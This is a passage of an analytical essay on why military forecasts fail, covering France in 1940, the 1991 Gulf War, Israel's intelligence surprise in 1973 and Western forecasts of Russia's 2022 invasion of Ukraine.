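An opponent's military journals are of limited help. Marshall noticed that Soviet writing on doctrine had stagnated in Stalin's last years, when the Soviet Union began almost all of its revolutionary weapons programmes, and that in the mid-1950s the country debated doctrine vigorously but changed its forces very little. He also suspected that a tank marshal who wrote against relying on rockets was speaking for the tank forces in a fight over resources rather than giving a considered view of modern war. Marshall was writing about which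 forces a country would build, not how they would fight, but anyone deriving α from published doctrine faces the same difficulty.

Experience has not shown which equation to use, either. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018), the political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out that nobody had found empirical support for either the three-to-one rule or Lanchester's theory. He added that modellers tend to hold force employment constant or leave it out because they believe they can't measure its effects.

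### France in 1940

When Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, it had about 2,440 tanks in the west. By the usual counts, France had about 3,250 there, and its British, Belgian and Dutch allies had several hundred more. If French and German tanks had been equally effective, the French would have destroyed every German tank under either of Lanchester's laws, with about 2,150 of their own left under the square law and about 810 under the linear law. To break even against the French alone, German tanks would have had to be about 1.8 times as effective under the square law and 1.3 times under the linear law.

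About six in ten of the German tanks were light models that carried only machine guns or a 20-mm cannon, while many French tanks had thicker armour and stronger guns. Scoring the weapons more carefully would therefore have widened the French lead and made the forecast worse.

German tanks broke through in the Ardennes within days, reached the Channel on 20 May, and cut off the best Allied armies. France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Germans had concentrated all their tanks in ten armoured divisions, in which infantry, artillery and engineers moved with the tanks, and seven of the ten went through the Ardennes. The French had some armoured divisions too, but they had spread a large part of their tanks among separate battalions that supported the infantry. Most German tanks also had radios, which made it easier for commanders to redirect them. At Sedan, the site of one of the decisive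 Meuse crossings, the Germans met a weak reserve division, while the best French mobile forces were advancing into Belgium.

Marshall cited the campaign to show that equal forces and equipment need not produce a stalemate. It is a good example, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doctrine. The Germans had more aircraft in action at the front, and their dive-bombers helped at the Meuse, so a tank count left out some relevant hardware too. The French also chose to send their best troops north, and could have chosen another plan. Most German planners knew their own doctrine well and still expected a long war of attrition. An outsider with perfect knowledge of German methods would probably not have forecast a French collapse in six weeks either, though he might have been less confident that France was safe.

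### How well does a material index predict?

One campaign can't settle how often counts fail, so political scientists have tested them on many conflicts. Their standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from a long-running data project on war. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world totals. A state with 20 per cent of the world's military spending and personnel and 5 per cent of the other four components scores 0.10. A state with 5 per cent of military spending and personnel and 12.5 per cent of the other four gets the same score, although it has only a quarter as many military personnel.

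To compare two countries, researchers usually take the capability ratio, which is one country's score divided by the sum of both. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. They then used machine-learning methods, which could weigh each component separately, to estimate each side's probability of winning from the same data. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio. When they substituted it for the ratio in 18 earlier studies, the models usually fitted the data better.

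The standard index predicts outcomes badly and leaves out doctrine and training, but the new score leaves them out too. Much of the new score's improvement came from combining the same material facts in a better way, so the old index's poor record is partly due to how it converts counts into an estimate of strength. The new score improves on guessing by ten times as much as the old index does, but the old index's improvement was very small, so many outcomes may still be unexplained.

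Disputes are also an imprecise test of military strength. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025), a statistical paper that still uses the index, defines them as incidents in which governments threaten, display or use force, so many never reach a battle. The side that cares more may win without being stronger. Governments also choose which disputes to enter. A weak state may avoid confronting a strong one unless it has some advantage that the index doesn't measure, which would make material strength look less useful than it is.

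*The Balance of Power and War* compares many measures of power, finds them all strongly correlated, and concludes that switching between them is unlikely to change most research much. Any measure will put the United States far above Luxembourg, and such pairs produce high correlations. But forecasts of a particular conflict depend on closer cases, where the measures may disagree. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which covers the Russo-Japanese War, Afghanistan and Ukraine, finds that comparisons of CINC scores or economic output are poor predictors of specific conflicts. It attributes the outcomes of these conflicts to factors including doctrine, readiness and the ability to project power.

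### Varying skill and technology separately

A statistical test can show that material measures predict badly without showing what they miss. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) tried to find the missing factors by studying the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He reports that 795,000 Coalition troops defeated an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks and lost 240 dead, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. Leading scholars and officials had tried hard to forecast Coalition casualties, but the best published forecast was about three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200.

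Air power does not fully explain the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 fought back, more tanks than the whole Israeli army had in 1967. On 26 February three American cavalry troops met part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. The first troop to make contact, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

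The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses had reconstructed this battle minute by minute for computer simulation. Biddle used the data to rerun it under different conditions, a design he explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). The simulation, Janus, gives all troops American-level skill unless the user introduces errors. To represent the Iraqis, he introduced two of their many mistakes: badly prepared positions and a failure to warn the main force that the enemy was approaching. He could then change the technology while holding the skill gap fixed, or remove the errors while keeping the weapons the same.

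When the Iraqi errors stayed but American equipment was less advanced, American losses rose about tenfold. Removing the errors left troops of American quality with Iraqi equipment, and Biddle concluded that Coalition casualties against them would probably have reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts, whatever the Coalition's technology. In his account, new weapons produced the extreme result only because Iraqi mistakes exposed targets to them. If so, the benefit of better technology depends on the enemy's skill, and no fixed score for an American tank can be right, because the tank is far more effective against crews in shallow positions than against crews who hide and prepare properly.

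Daryl Press was one of several analysts who disagreed with Biddle. He thought that superior technology and superior skill were each enough by itself. At Burqan, US Marines without the most advanced equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al Batin, he argued, Iraqi tank guns could not penetrate the American M1 tank even at close range. Biddle answered that Burqan was mostly a defence, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, he said, at least 76 Iraqi T-72 tanks scored only four to eleven hits at point-blank range, so the defence was not skilled, but they still destroyed four M1s, so the tank was not invulnerable. He also objected that Press had explained why the Coalition won easily, whereas Biddle wanted to explain why its losses were so much lower than in earlier easy victories.

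The Marines are a harder problem for Biddle than Burqan alone suggests. Their two divisions attacked mainly with M60 tanks from the 1960s, and lost fewer tanks than the Army with its M1s. Biddle uses this to argue against the view that ground technology explains the low losses. But if older tanks did as well in the real war, the tenfold increase in losses in the simulation needs explaining. He replies that the Marines had support from advanced air power, which exploited Iraqi mistakes as the M1 did elsewhere. This saves his argument by widening "technology" to include aircraft, and moves him somewhat closer to another critic, Thomas Keaney, who put more weight on air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts proposed instead that losses were low because the Coalition knew better where both sides' forces were.

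The simulation can't settle the dispute. It covers one exceptionally well-documented battle on nearly featureless desert, and its results depend on how the programmers represented hits, concealment and errors. Biddle concedes that a simulation is not reality and combines it with the historical record. Still, his design has an advantage over most arguments about the war because he changed one factor at a time and reported the results.

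Biddle later turned the claim into a general theory in a book. The review *Military Power* (2005) summarises the theory as saying that how an army uses its forces matters as much to the outcome of land battles as the number of troops and the sophistication of their weapons. Biddle calls the crucial pattern the modern system, which combines cover, dispersion, suppressing fire, small units that can act on their own, and reserves kept in depth. Since 1918, armies that fight this way have been able to survive modern firepower, while armies that can't suffer more as weapons improve. By this theory, counting equipment overrates a well-equipped but clumsy army such as Iraq's and underrates the North Vietnamese army of 1965–72. *Evolution or Revolution?*, an essay in a journal's discussion of the book, praised it as a major contribution and remarked that political scientists often use power as a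 central concept with little effort to understand its sources.

Biddle described the track record of forecasts based on force employment as "poor" too, as the Dupuy Institute notes. A forecaster in January 1991 could count Iraq's tanks fairly accurately. To use Biddle's explanation, he would also have had to know that Republican Guard crews would shoot badly, dig in badly and fail to warn each other, even though many observers took Iraq's recent eight-year war with Iran as a sign of experience.

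## How analysts fill in what they cannot see: Israel in 1973

An analyst who can't see how an army will fight still has to make assumptions about it, often without noticing. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) used experiments by cognitive psychologists to explain to CIA analysts how this happens.

Analysts often fill a gap by mirror-imaging, or forecasting what their own government would do. In 1977 American analysts had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many dismissed the evidence, Heuer recalls, because South Africa had no enemy against whom it could use a bomb. South Africa later admitted that it had built six. Western analysts made a similar mistake about the Russian air force before 2022.

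Heuer also warned that vivid, concrete information sways people more than its value as evidence justifies. A report of a bomber shipment includes a date, a number and perhaps a photograph, but a plan to fight without bombers may exist only in the minds of a few staff officers, and a report of it reads like speculation.

Analysts find it even harder to allow for evidence that nobody has. Heuer describes an experiment in which psychologists showed experienced mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery, ignition and fuel system, and one for all other problems. The mechanics estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. A second group saw a diagram with several branches missing. They should have added the whole share of the missing branches to "other problems", but added only about half. People who weren't mechanics did worse.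 A list of what an enemy needs before he can attack is incomplete in the same way, because it omits any way of attacking that the analysts have not thought of.

### A forecast that rested on missing aircraft

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in six days and took Egypt's Sinai peninsula up to the Suez Canal. Its air force destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and its tanks then crossed the desert with relative ease. Over the next six years Israeli military intelligence formed a view of when Egypt would fight again, which Israelis later called "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the 1973 war, the conception held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force. It also held that Syria would launch an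 all-out attack only together with Egypt.

The reasoning about Egypt ran roughly as follows:

1. Egypt wants the Sinai back, so a war would be a campaign to reconquer it.
2. To reconquer it, Egypt must send tanks across open desert.
3. Tanks in open desert can't survive if the enemy controls the air.
4. Egyptian pilots can't beat Israeli pilots, so Egypt must destroy Israel's aircraft on the ground or deter Israel from using them.
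5. For that it needs long-range bombers or missiles, which it will not have for another year or two.
6. Egypt will therefore not attack before then.

The conclusion is about what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, intended to do. But the part of the argument that analysts could most easily check from month to month was whether the weapons had arrived. A judgement about intention had become an equipment checklist, and the missing items worked as a tripwire: as long as Egypt didn't have them, Israel could feel safe. (Some AI laws now use an amount of training compute as a similar tripwire.)

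The Israeli journalist Amir Oren argues in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (2023) that the checklist came from Egyptian discussions and documents, not just from speculation at headquarters. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor Gamal Abdel Nasser, had passed them to Israel.

Many Egyptian generals also thought this way. Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a study for the US Army's staff college, describes a January 1972 meeting at which the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued against a limited war. Sadiq wanted to wait for a force of 250,000 men that could defeat Israel decisively, and stressed that Egypt's air force could not yet challenge Israel's. Egyptian army studies predicted 17,000 casualties from crossing the canal alone. Israeli analysts were therefore not simply projecting their own ideas onto Egypt, since its war minister held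 much the same view.

The analysts had also considered skill. Israeli pilots flew about 200 hours a year and Egyptian pilots about 70, and both sides knew that Israel's air force was better. Mirror-imaging had more influence on Israel's own war plans. Gawrych writes that Israeli commanders expected the Arabs to fight "Israel's kind of war", in which aircraft and tanks met head-on over open ground.

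### How Egypt did without the aircraft

Sadat dismissed Sadiq in October 1972 and chose a smaller aim. He wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock by inflicting losses on Israel and drawing in the United States, and he did not need the whole Sinai to do that. He had already told his commanders, with some exaggeration, that holding even ten centimetres of it would help him.

With a smaller aim, Egypt could rely on anti-aircraft missiles instead of having to win control of the air or destroy Israel's airfields. Its Soviet-made missiles near the canal could cover about 20 kilometres of the Sinai. The planners limited the first advance to 12 to 15 kilometres, so that Israeli aircraft would have to come within range of the missiles to attack it.

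The first Egyptian infantry across the canal were to ambush the tanks that Israel would rush there. They carried Sagger guided missiles, effective at up to a mile, and RPG-7 rocket launchers, effective at up to about 325 yards. Israel had built up its tank forces after 1967 and neglected infantry and artillery, so its armoured units had few means of suppressing soldiers on foot.

Israel had also raised a sand rampart 20 to 25 metres high on its side of the canal. Israeli planners thought Egypt would need at least 24 hours, and possibly 48, to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead. Clearing one passage meant removing 1,500 cubic metres of sand, which took sixty men, a bulldozer and 600 pounds of explosives five to six hours. At the end of 1971 a young Egyptian officer suggested washing the sand away with pumps. Five pumps could clear a passage in two to three hours. Egypt used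 them in training exercises, but the Israelis apparently didn't appreciate their significance.

All this took a lot of hardware, and most of it could be counted. But Israel's analysts were counting bombers, because they had assumed a method of war that required them. A different assumption would have led them to look at missiles, bridges and pumps.

Egypt and Syria attacked at 14:05 on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar. By dawn the next day Egypt had about 50,000 troops and 400 tanks across the Suez Canal and had lost 280 men. Israel lost 30 aircraft in the first 27 hours. Its armoured division in the Sinai went from 291 tanks to about 100 by the end of the second morning.

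Earlier warning might not have prevented Israel's initial losses. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, argues that the method and place of the attack surprised Israel as well as its timing. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) cites the memoir of Jackie Even, deputy commander of an Israeli division in the war, which suggests that the first battles might have gone no better, and perhaps worse, if the army had deployed in time. The fighting on 8 October gives this some support. Two Israeli battalions of about 25 tanks each charged the same bridgehead, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and each lost 18 tanks within minutes. The Egyptian method was only part of the cause, since confused orders and a lack of air support also contributed.

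Egypt's weakness in the air still mattered. When its tanks advanced beyond the missile cover on 14 October, Israel destroyed about 250 of them, and Israeli troops crossed the canal westwards the next night. Israel won militarily after 19 days, but more than 2,600 Israelis died. Its analysts had been broadly right about what would happen if Egypt tried to retake the Sinai, but wrong to think that this was the only war Egypt might start.

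### Why the warnings didn't change the forecast

Egypt hid its preparations behind its annual manoeuvres, which it had announced well in advance. Units marched to the canal to train and marched back, leaving some of their men behind. On 4 October the government announced that it was releasing 20,000 troops. Israeli intelligence noticed far more radio traffic and troops near the canal than in a normal exercise, but it kept to its estimate of a low probability of war. Its position was stronger because in May the Israeli government had called up some reservists at great cost, although military intelligence thought war very unlikely, and no attack came.

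On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union flew its officials' families out of Egypt and Syria. No senior Israeli commander could explain this. Gawrych writes that Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, lost some of his confidence but soon took comfort again in the belief that Egypt would not fight a major war without a capable air force.

Heuer advised analysts to ask whether a piece of evidence would also appear if a rival explanation were true. Troops at the canal fitted an exercise almost as well as an attack, but the departure of the families fitted an attack much better. A made-up calculation shows why even the departure might not change an analyst's mind. Suppose that troops mass at the canal before every attack and in nine out of ten exercises, and that the Soviet Union would remove families before one attack in two but during only one exercise in twenty. Seeing the troops then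 multiplies the odds of war by only 1.1, while seeing the families leave multiplies them by ten. An analyst who starts from a 2 per cent chance of war reaches about 18 per cent after both reports. One who starts from 0.1 per cent, because Egypt has no bombers, reaches about 1 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the first has much reason to call up the reserves.

Zeira also misjudged an absence of evidence. He told the Agranat Commission that secret listening devices were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong, because they should have picked up signs of an attack. Israel switched them on for only a few hours, several days before the war, and they picked up nothing unusual. This reassured Israeli leaders, although devices that were off most of the time could reveal little about Egypt's plans. Scholars have argued that Zeira refused to use them earlier because he feared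 losing them, which he disputes.

### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission published its interim report in April 1974 and gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. The first was the intelligence chiefs' "obdurate adherence" to the conception, which had become obsolete in practice. The second was Zeira's assurance to the army that he could give enough warning of an all-out attack for it to mobilise its reserves in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute assurance. The third was how analysts treated the many warnings that came in during the last days. The deployment on both fronts was unprecedented in size, yet they explained it as defensive in Syria and as an exercise in Egypt.

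The army had built its defence on Zeira's promise of advance warning. It had no detailed plan for its regular troops alone to hold off Egypt and Syria, and it had only 18,000 troops in the Sinai when the war began. Zeira gave a definite warning at about 4:30 on the morning of the attack, but he predicted that the war would start at 18:00, about four hours later than it did. The commission also objected that military intelligence alone assessed intelligence for the government, so ministers heard only one view.

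The Agranat Commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research Aryeh Shalev, and the chief of staff David Elazar. It found that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had not been obliged to order more precautions than his generals recommended, and it praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for deciding to mobilise fully on the morning of the attack.

Zeira and Shalev later argued in their defence that they had accurately reported the capability and readiness of the Egyptian and Syrian armies. Zeira thought these reports should have been enough for the army to call up its reserves. But Israel relied on reservists with civilian jobs and could not mobilise every time its neighbours were able to attack, so its leaders also needed a judgement of intention, which Zeira had willingly given them before the war.

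### What the Americans found

American analysts made the same mistake with largely separate sources. In a postmortem dated 20 December 1973, the staff of the director of central intelligence judged the prewar intelligence inconclusive but "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", and called the analysts' conclusions "starkly" wrong. The CIA historian Matthew Penney quotes the postmortem in CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) and collects common explanations for the failure. American analysts assumed that Israel would know if it was in danger, thought the Arabs incapable of a well-disguised surprise attack, and believed that no rational leader would start a war he expected to lose.

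In a CIA summary of the declassified documents, the agency faults its analysts for not exploring whether leaders might risk defeat for political ends. But the documents include a National Intelligence Estimate from May 1973 in which American analysts wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". This described Sadat's strategy fairly well, but five months later the analysts did not apply it to the troops at the canal.

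State Department analysts did start from Sadat's political aims. In a May 1973 memo, later published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, they judged the chance of war by autumn to be "better than even". According to Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, signals analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) had also concluded by September, from Egyptian communications, that Egypt would attack in early October. Two days before the war, the agency took the unusual step of sending an officer to brief the CIA. CIA analysts were receiving about 200 NSA reports a week on the preparations but still thought they were for an exercise. Keeley relies partly on the NSA's own histories, and most of the original reports remain secret, so it is hard to know how clear the warnings looked at the time.

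The people who began the postmortem saw this difficulty. In the CIA's *Post-Mortem on Middle East War* (1973), a set of memos from that October, one officer lists the signs of an attack and calls the list impressive. He adds that he picked the more positive signs, and that the signs against an attack were "not so easily listed". He also notes that analysts had seen Egypt's activity in late September as "carbon copies" of earlier exercises, and says the inquiry must find out how the activity differed from those exercises and why analysts discounted the differences.

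### Was the conception really to blame?

Oren denies that groupthink among intelligence analysts caused the surprise. He argues that governments and armies have to act on some set of assumptions, and that the Israeli ones were flexible and open to debate. He points out that Israel's leaders set aside the "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war. They decided on a full alert for the regular forces, but he says it never took effect. They didn't call up the reserves because they trusted the regulars to hold. He thinks the real groupthink was this confidence in the standing army and the accompanying lack of urgency about negotiating over territory. He accuses the commission of protecting the politicians, and reports that one member, Yigael Yadin, had asked Meir's confidants whether she would make him a minister.

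Oren is right that analysts can't work without assumptions, and this one is more defensible because it came from Egyptian sources. But he accepts that it needed constant updating, which the Israelis failed to do. He considers another mistake about capability more important. Israel trusted its regulars to stop an Egyptian crossing because it expected Egypt to cross slowly and fight as badly as it had in 1967.

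Another objection is that the analysts misapplied their own checklist, because Egypt was acquiring the equipment on it. In ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part*, a former director of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, writes that in 1972 and 1973 its best sources sent hundreds of reports of Egypt acquiring long-range bombers with air-to-surface missiles, Scud missiles that could reach Israeli cities, and bridges and equipment for breaking through ramparts. He also counts 23 unequivocal warnings of war from mid-July 1973. He is defending his own service, and his memory may not be exact. He recalls hearing at midday on 6 October that water hoses had breached the canal embankment, but the Egyptians did not begin crossing until after two o'clock.

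The clearest case is the Scud missiles, which reached Egypt before the war, in early summer 1973 according to Oren or mid-September according to Gawrych. Israeli intelligence officers argued over whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them, and concluded that the Egyptian army could not use them yet. Even correct answers might not have settled whether Egypt had what analysts thought it needed before it would attack, because there were two versions of that condition. A few Scuds might be enough if Egypt needed to deter Israel from bombing its cities, but not if it needed to paralyse Israel's airfields. Analysts who believed that Egypt would not attack could treat the condition as unmet by choosing the stricter version.

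Israel's confidence may have rested only partly on equipment. In INSS's *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War*, the historian Zaki Shalom examines a speech Dayan gave to security officials in July 1973. Dayan spoke less about the military balance than about the thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he thought made war less likely, and about weaknesses in Arab society. If other leaders reasoned as he did, confirmed deliveries of bombers might not have alarmed them as much as the conception implied.

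After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to argue against prevailing assessments. Bar recounts in *7 October* (2024) that in September 2023, as the Israeli media marked the war's fiftieth anniversary, the commander of the army's signals intelligence unit wrote to his staff that the same error could recur. Two weeks later, Hamas surprised Israel with an attack from Gaza.

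## How a shared mistake survives: Ukraine in 2022

Israel's government relied on one intelligence service for its forecast in 1973, but before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, dozens of research institutes and newspapers in several countries published their own forecasts, and most made the same mistake. Two weeks before the invasion, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours. Cohen and O'Brien collected many similar forecasts for their CSIS postmortem, including one analyst's view that Russia could devastate the Ukrainian army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes and another's that the conflict could be "basically over in a day or so".

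Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv after a few weeks. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Angus King reminded Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, that officials had told senators Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier replied that the agencies had been "really focused on the Russian forces at the time".

### Five kinds of evidence

Cohen and O'Brien sorted the evidence in the 181 publications they studied into five kinds: numerical, qualitative, doctrinal, experiential, and political and social. They found that analysts seldom explained how they weighed the evidence, but reached much the same forecast whichever kind they used.

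The numerical evidence included Russia's 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160, and large Russian leads in tanks and guns. These were national totals, and Russia's invasion force was much smaller. One of the most detailed prewar calculations put 150,000 to 175,000 Russian troops near the border, with at most 100,000 in the strike force. Ukraine's army, without its air force and navy, had about 150,000. Russia therefore fell far short of the three-to-one rule, and Strachan notes that it had not even tried to reach that ratio locally. Analysts who applied the rule to the invasion force would have had reason to doubt a quick Russian victory.

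Analysts also judged Russia's soldiers and weapons to be much better than Ukraine's. Since 2008 Russia had bought new aircraft and missiles and replaced many conscripts with professional soldiers. According to Cohen and O'Brien, analysts generally asserted Russia's advantage without proving it, and seemed to rely on Russian claims. But Ukraine had been modernising too. By 2019 it had added five artillery brigades and a regiment, which gave it the second-largest artillery force in Europe, after Russia's.

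Ukraine's artillery, more than Western anti-tank missiles, was the key to stopping the Russian columns, according to Michael Kofman's chapter "The Russia-Ukraine War: Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics" in Brands's *War in Ukraine* (2024). Kofman is an American specialist on the Russian military and one of the best-known participants in the dispute over the forecasts. Anyone could have counted Ukraine's guns, so in this case analysts gave hardware too little weight.

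Analysts described Russia as a world "trendsetter" in doctrine. They admired the Soviet theory of deep battle from the 1930s and assumed that the Russian army had inherited it. They also praised a newer approach called active defence, which relied on long-range fire and avoided attacks likely to bring heavy losses. They admired the battalion tactical group as another innovation, which gave a battalion of infantry and armoured vehicles its own artillery and air defence. They saw Ukraine mainly as a country trying to copy NATO.

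The evidence that Russian forces were experienced came largely from Syria, where Russia had intervened in 2015. Its air force flew about 9,000 sorties there, and a RAND commentary in January 2022 reported that 92 per cent of Russian pilots had recent combat experience in Syria. The commentary added that they had little experience of flying through hostile air defences, which they would face over Ukraine. Commentators also credited Russian ground troops with experience from Syria, although Russia had sent few of them and Syrians did most of the ground fighting. Analysts took Russia's large Zapad exercises as further proof of its skill, even though Russian commanders had largely scripted them.

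Ukrainian troops had meanwhile been fighting Russian and Russian-backed forces in the eastern Donbas region since 2014, in conditions much closer to those of 2022, but analysts gave this experience little weight. Russia had made no significant advance there since February 2015. Cohen and O'Brien attribute this mainly to Ukraine's improvement, while some analysts at the time thought that Moscow was deliberately keeping the conflict small. The stalemate could be read either way, but it should at least have made analysts less certain that Ukraine would collapse within days.

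The political and social evidence was the most one-sided. Analysts often described Ukraine as corrupt, divided and unsure of its identity, and some doubted that Russian speakers in the east would resist. They rarely mentioned corruption in the Russian army except as a problem that reforms had largely solved. A 2020 Economist article about how well the Russian army had recovered reported that prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials with corruption the year before. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's perspective, all in the weeks or months before the invasion.

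### What the army could actually do

These analysts discussed Russia's written doctrine at length and thought highly of it, but they paid far less attention to whether Russian units could carry it out, which depended on training, supply, command and honest reporting.

Cohen and O'Brien found few analyses devoted to Russian logistics, one of them a short article in War on the Rocks. Larger studies usually asserted, with little evidence, that Russia could supply its forces. Analysts discussed training and morale more often, but mostly assumed that professional soldiers would be well trained and motivated.

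According to Kofman, a Russian brigade of 3,500 to 4,000 men could in practice produce only two battalion tactical groups of perhaps 600 men each, about a third of its strength. Some of the rest were conscripts, whom Russia could legally use only in wartime, and the army had cut its infantry to save money. The groups therefore had plenty of guns and armour but few soldiers to protect the vehicles, clear towns or hold ground. About a third of the invasion force consisted of auxiliaries from the occupied Donbas and national guard units intended for the occupation. A more careful count of infantry would have exposed much of this weakness, even without a theory of morale.

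Secrecy made the problems worse. Russian commanders kept the plan from their troops until the last days before the invasion, so units had no time to repair vehicles or prepare for battle. In the first days, Russia lost significant numbers of armoured vehicles to poor maintenance rather than enemy fire.

Western analysts expected a "shock and awe" air campaign, with heavy strikes that would quickly paralyse Ukraine. As Strachan points out, that was an American idea, and analysts who expected it from Russia were mirror-imaging. Kofman writes that Russia had placed most of its long-range firepower on the ground. Its air force had never fought a campaign against a network of ground-based air defences, and had trained little for one because NATO, its main expected opponent, relies on aircraft and has few such defences. Judging from American campaigns against weaker defences in Iraq and Yugoslavia,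 he thinks Russia would have needed several months, with no certainty of success. Russian planners wanted surprise and expected a quick collapse, so they had no time for that. Closer attention to Russian doctrine would have improved this forecast.

How much corruption mattered is less clear. Cohen and O'Brien show that analysts hardly discussed it, but they do not measure its effect on the battlefield. Kofman concludes that the quality of Russian troops and other intangible factors mattered less in the invasion than how Russia structured, organised and used its forces.

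### How the consensus lasted

Cohen and O'Brien estimate that between 10 and 20 analysts dominated public discussion of the two armies. Most had degrees in political science and had spent their careers in think tanks. They cited one another's work, gave interviews to the same newspapers and briefed governments and intelligence agencies. A minister who read one of their reports, a newspaper article and an official briefing might have been getting the views of the same few people each time.

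A standard statistical formula shows how much such overlap can reduce the value of agreement. Suppose that n forecasters make errors of about the same size, and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average forecast is then only as reliable as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 181 forecasts and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 9.5. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2. Cohen and O'Brien did not estimate this correlation, and their 181 publications include background articles as well as forecasts, but people who read the same tables and each other's reports probably made similar errors.

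The forecast was hard to criticize because analysts did not state their methods. If an analyst had written that Russia would win because it had three times as many troops at the front, readers could have checked the number and found it wrong. Analysts who moved between aircraft totals, Russia's campaign in Syria and Ukrainian corruption gave readers no single claim to refute.

Analysts also borrowed conclusions from the country they were studying. Many were specialists on Russia, and Cohen and O'Brien think they had tacitly absorbed Russian doubts about whether Ukraine was a real nation. Strachan adds that America's allies often accepted ideas from Washington without considering whether they fitted their own circumstances. War games had also encouraged analysts to borrow conclusions. RAND had studied how quickly Russia could overrun the Baltic states, where NATO had few heavy forces, but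 this was a poor guide to an invasion of Ukraine, a much larger country with a large army of its own.

Some people did have better information about Ukraine. Canada, Britain and the United States had sent teams to train its army after 2014, and some of the most optimistic commentators in 2022 were soldiers who had advised it. But the British government treated its trainers' reports as records of defence engagement, meaning cooperation with a friendly country, and filed them separately. Officials did not use them to judge how ready Ukraine was for war or share them at a higher level. The British reports seem never to have reached the people who could have used them, whereas American experts had at least considered the reports of Japan's oxygen torpedo in 1940 before rejecting them.

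Those reports might not have settled the matter, since trainers can be too optimistic about soldiers they have taught. But they would have added evidence from outside the same small circle.

Analysts also had reasons not to dissent. Cohen and O'Brien argue that careers in a small field depend on the approval of its leading figures, and that US Defense Department funding gave analysts little incentive to play down Russian strength. Being wrong did them little professional harm. In an interview published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, Cohen and O'Brien said that the analysts who had been most wrong before the war were still among the most influential. News media rewarded certainty, and some specialists became regular television guests after the invasion.

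Many experts remained confident after the failed forecasts. In January 2023, Foreign Affairs asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Most thought not, though opinions varied widely. Even so, 44 rated their confidence at seven or more out of ten, and only 15 at four or less, according to The National Interest.

The forecasts may also have affected military aid to Ukraine. If Russia was bound to win within days, weapons sent to Ukraine would arrive too late or fall into Russian hands. Sixteen days before the invasion, one analyst told a British parliamentary committee that Ukraine was not going to win a conventional fight, so equipping it for guerrilla war made more sense. Cohen and O'Brien believe that such advice restricted aid. If so, the forecasts could have helped cause the defeat they predicted.

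### Who got it wrong?

Specialists on the Russian military have disputed much of this account. The fullest reply is *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) by Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian armed forces at the University of Nottingham. She responds to articles that Cohen and O'Brien wrote before their postmortem, and denies that specialists agreed Russia would win quickly.

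She blames politicians, generals and commentators who had ignored Russia for two decades. In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?" and concluded that Russia was "neither a threat nor a partner". A few weeks later Russia seized Crimea almost without a fight. Western officials then went to the other extreme and described Russia as a master of a new kind of war. Specialists tried to correct them. Dmitry Gorenburg wrote in 2014 that Crimea revealed nothing about Russia's ability to coordinate ground, naval and air units against a capable enemy. In 2016 the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger.

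Renz adds that morale, leadership and corruption are hard to measure in any country, and that authoritarian Russia had become almost closed to Western researchers. Poor morale and leadership had not prevented success in Crimea or Syria. Most specialists on Russia also lacked the language and local knowledge to study Ukraine, since few Western universities taught Ukrainian.

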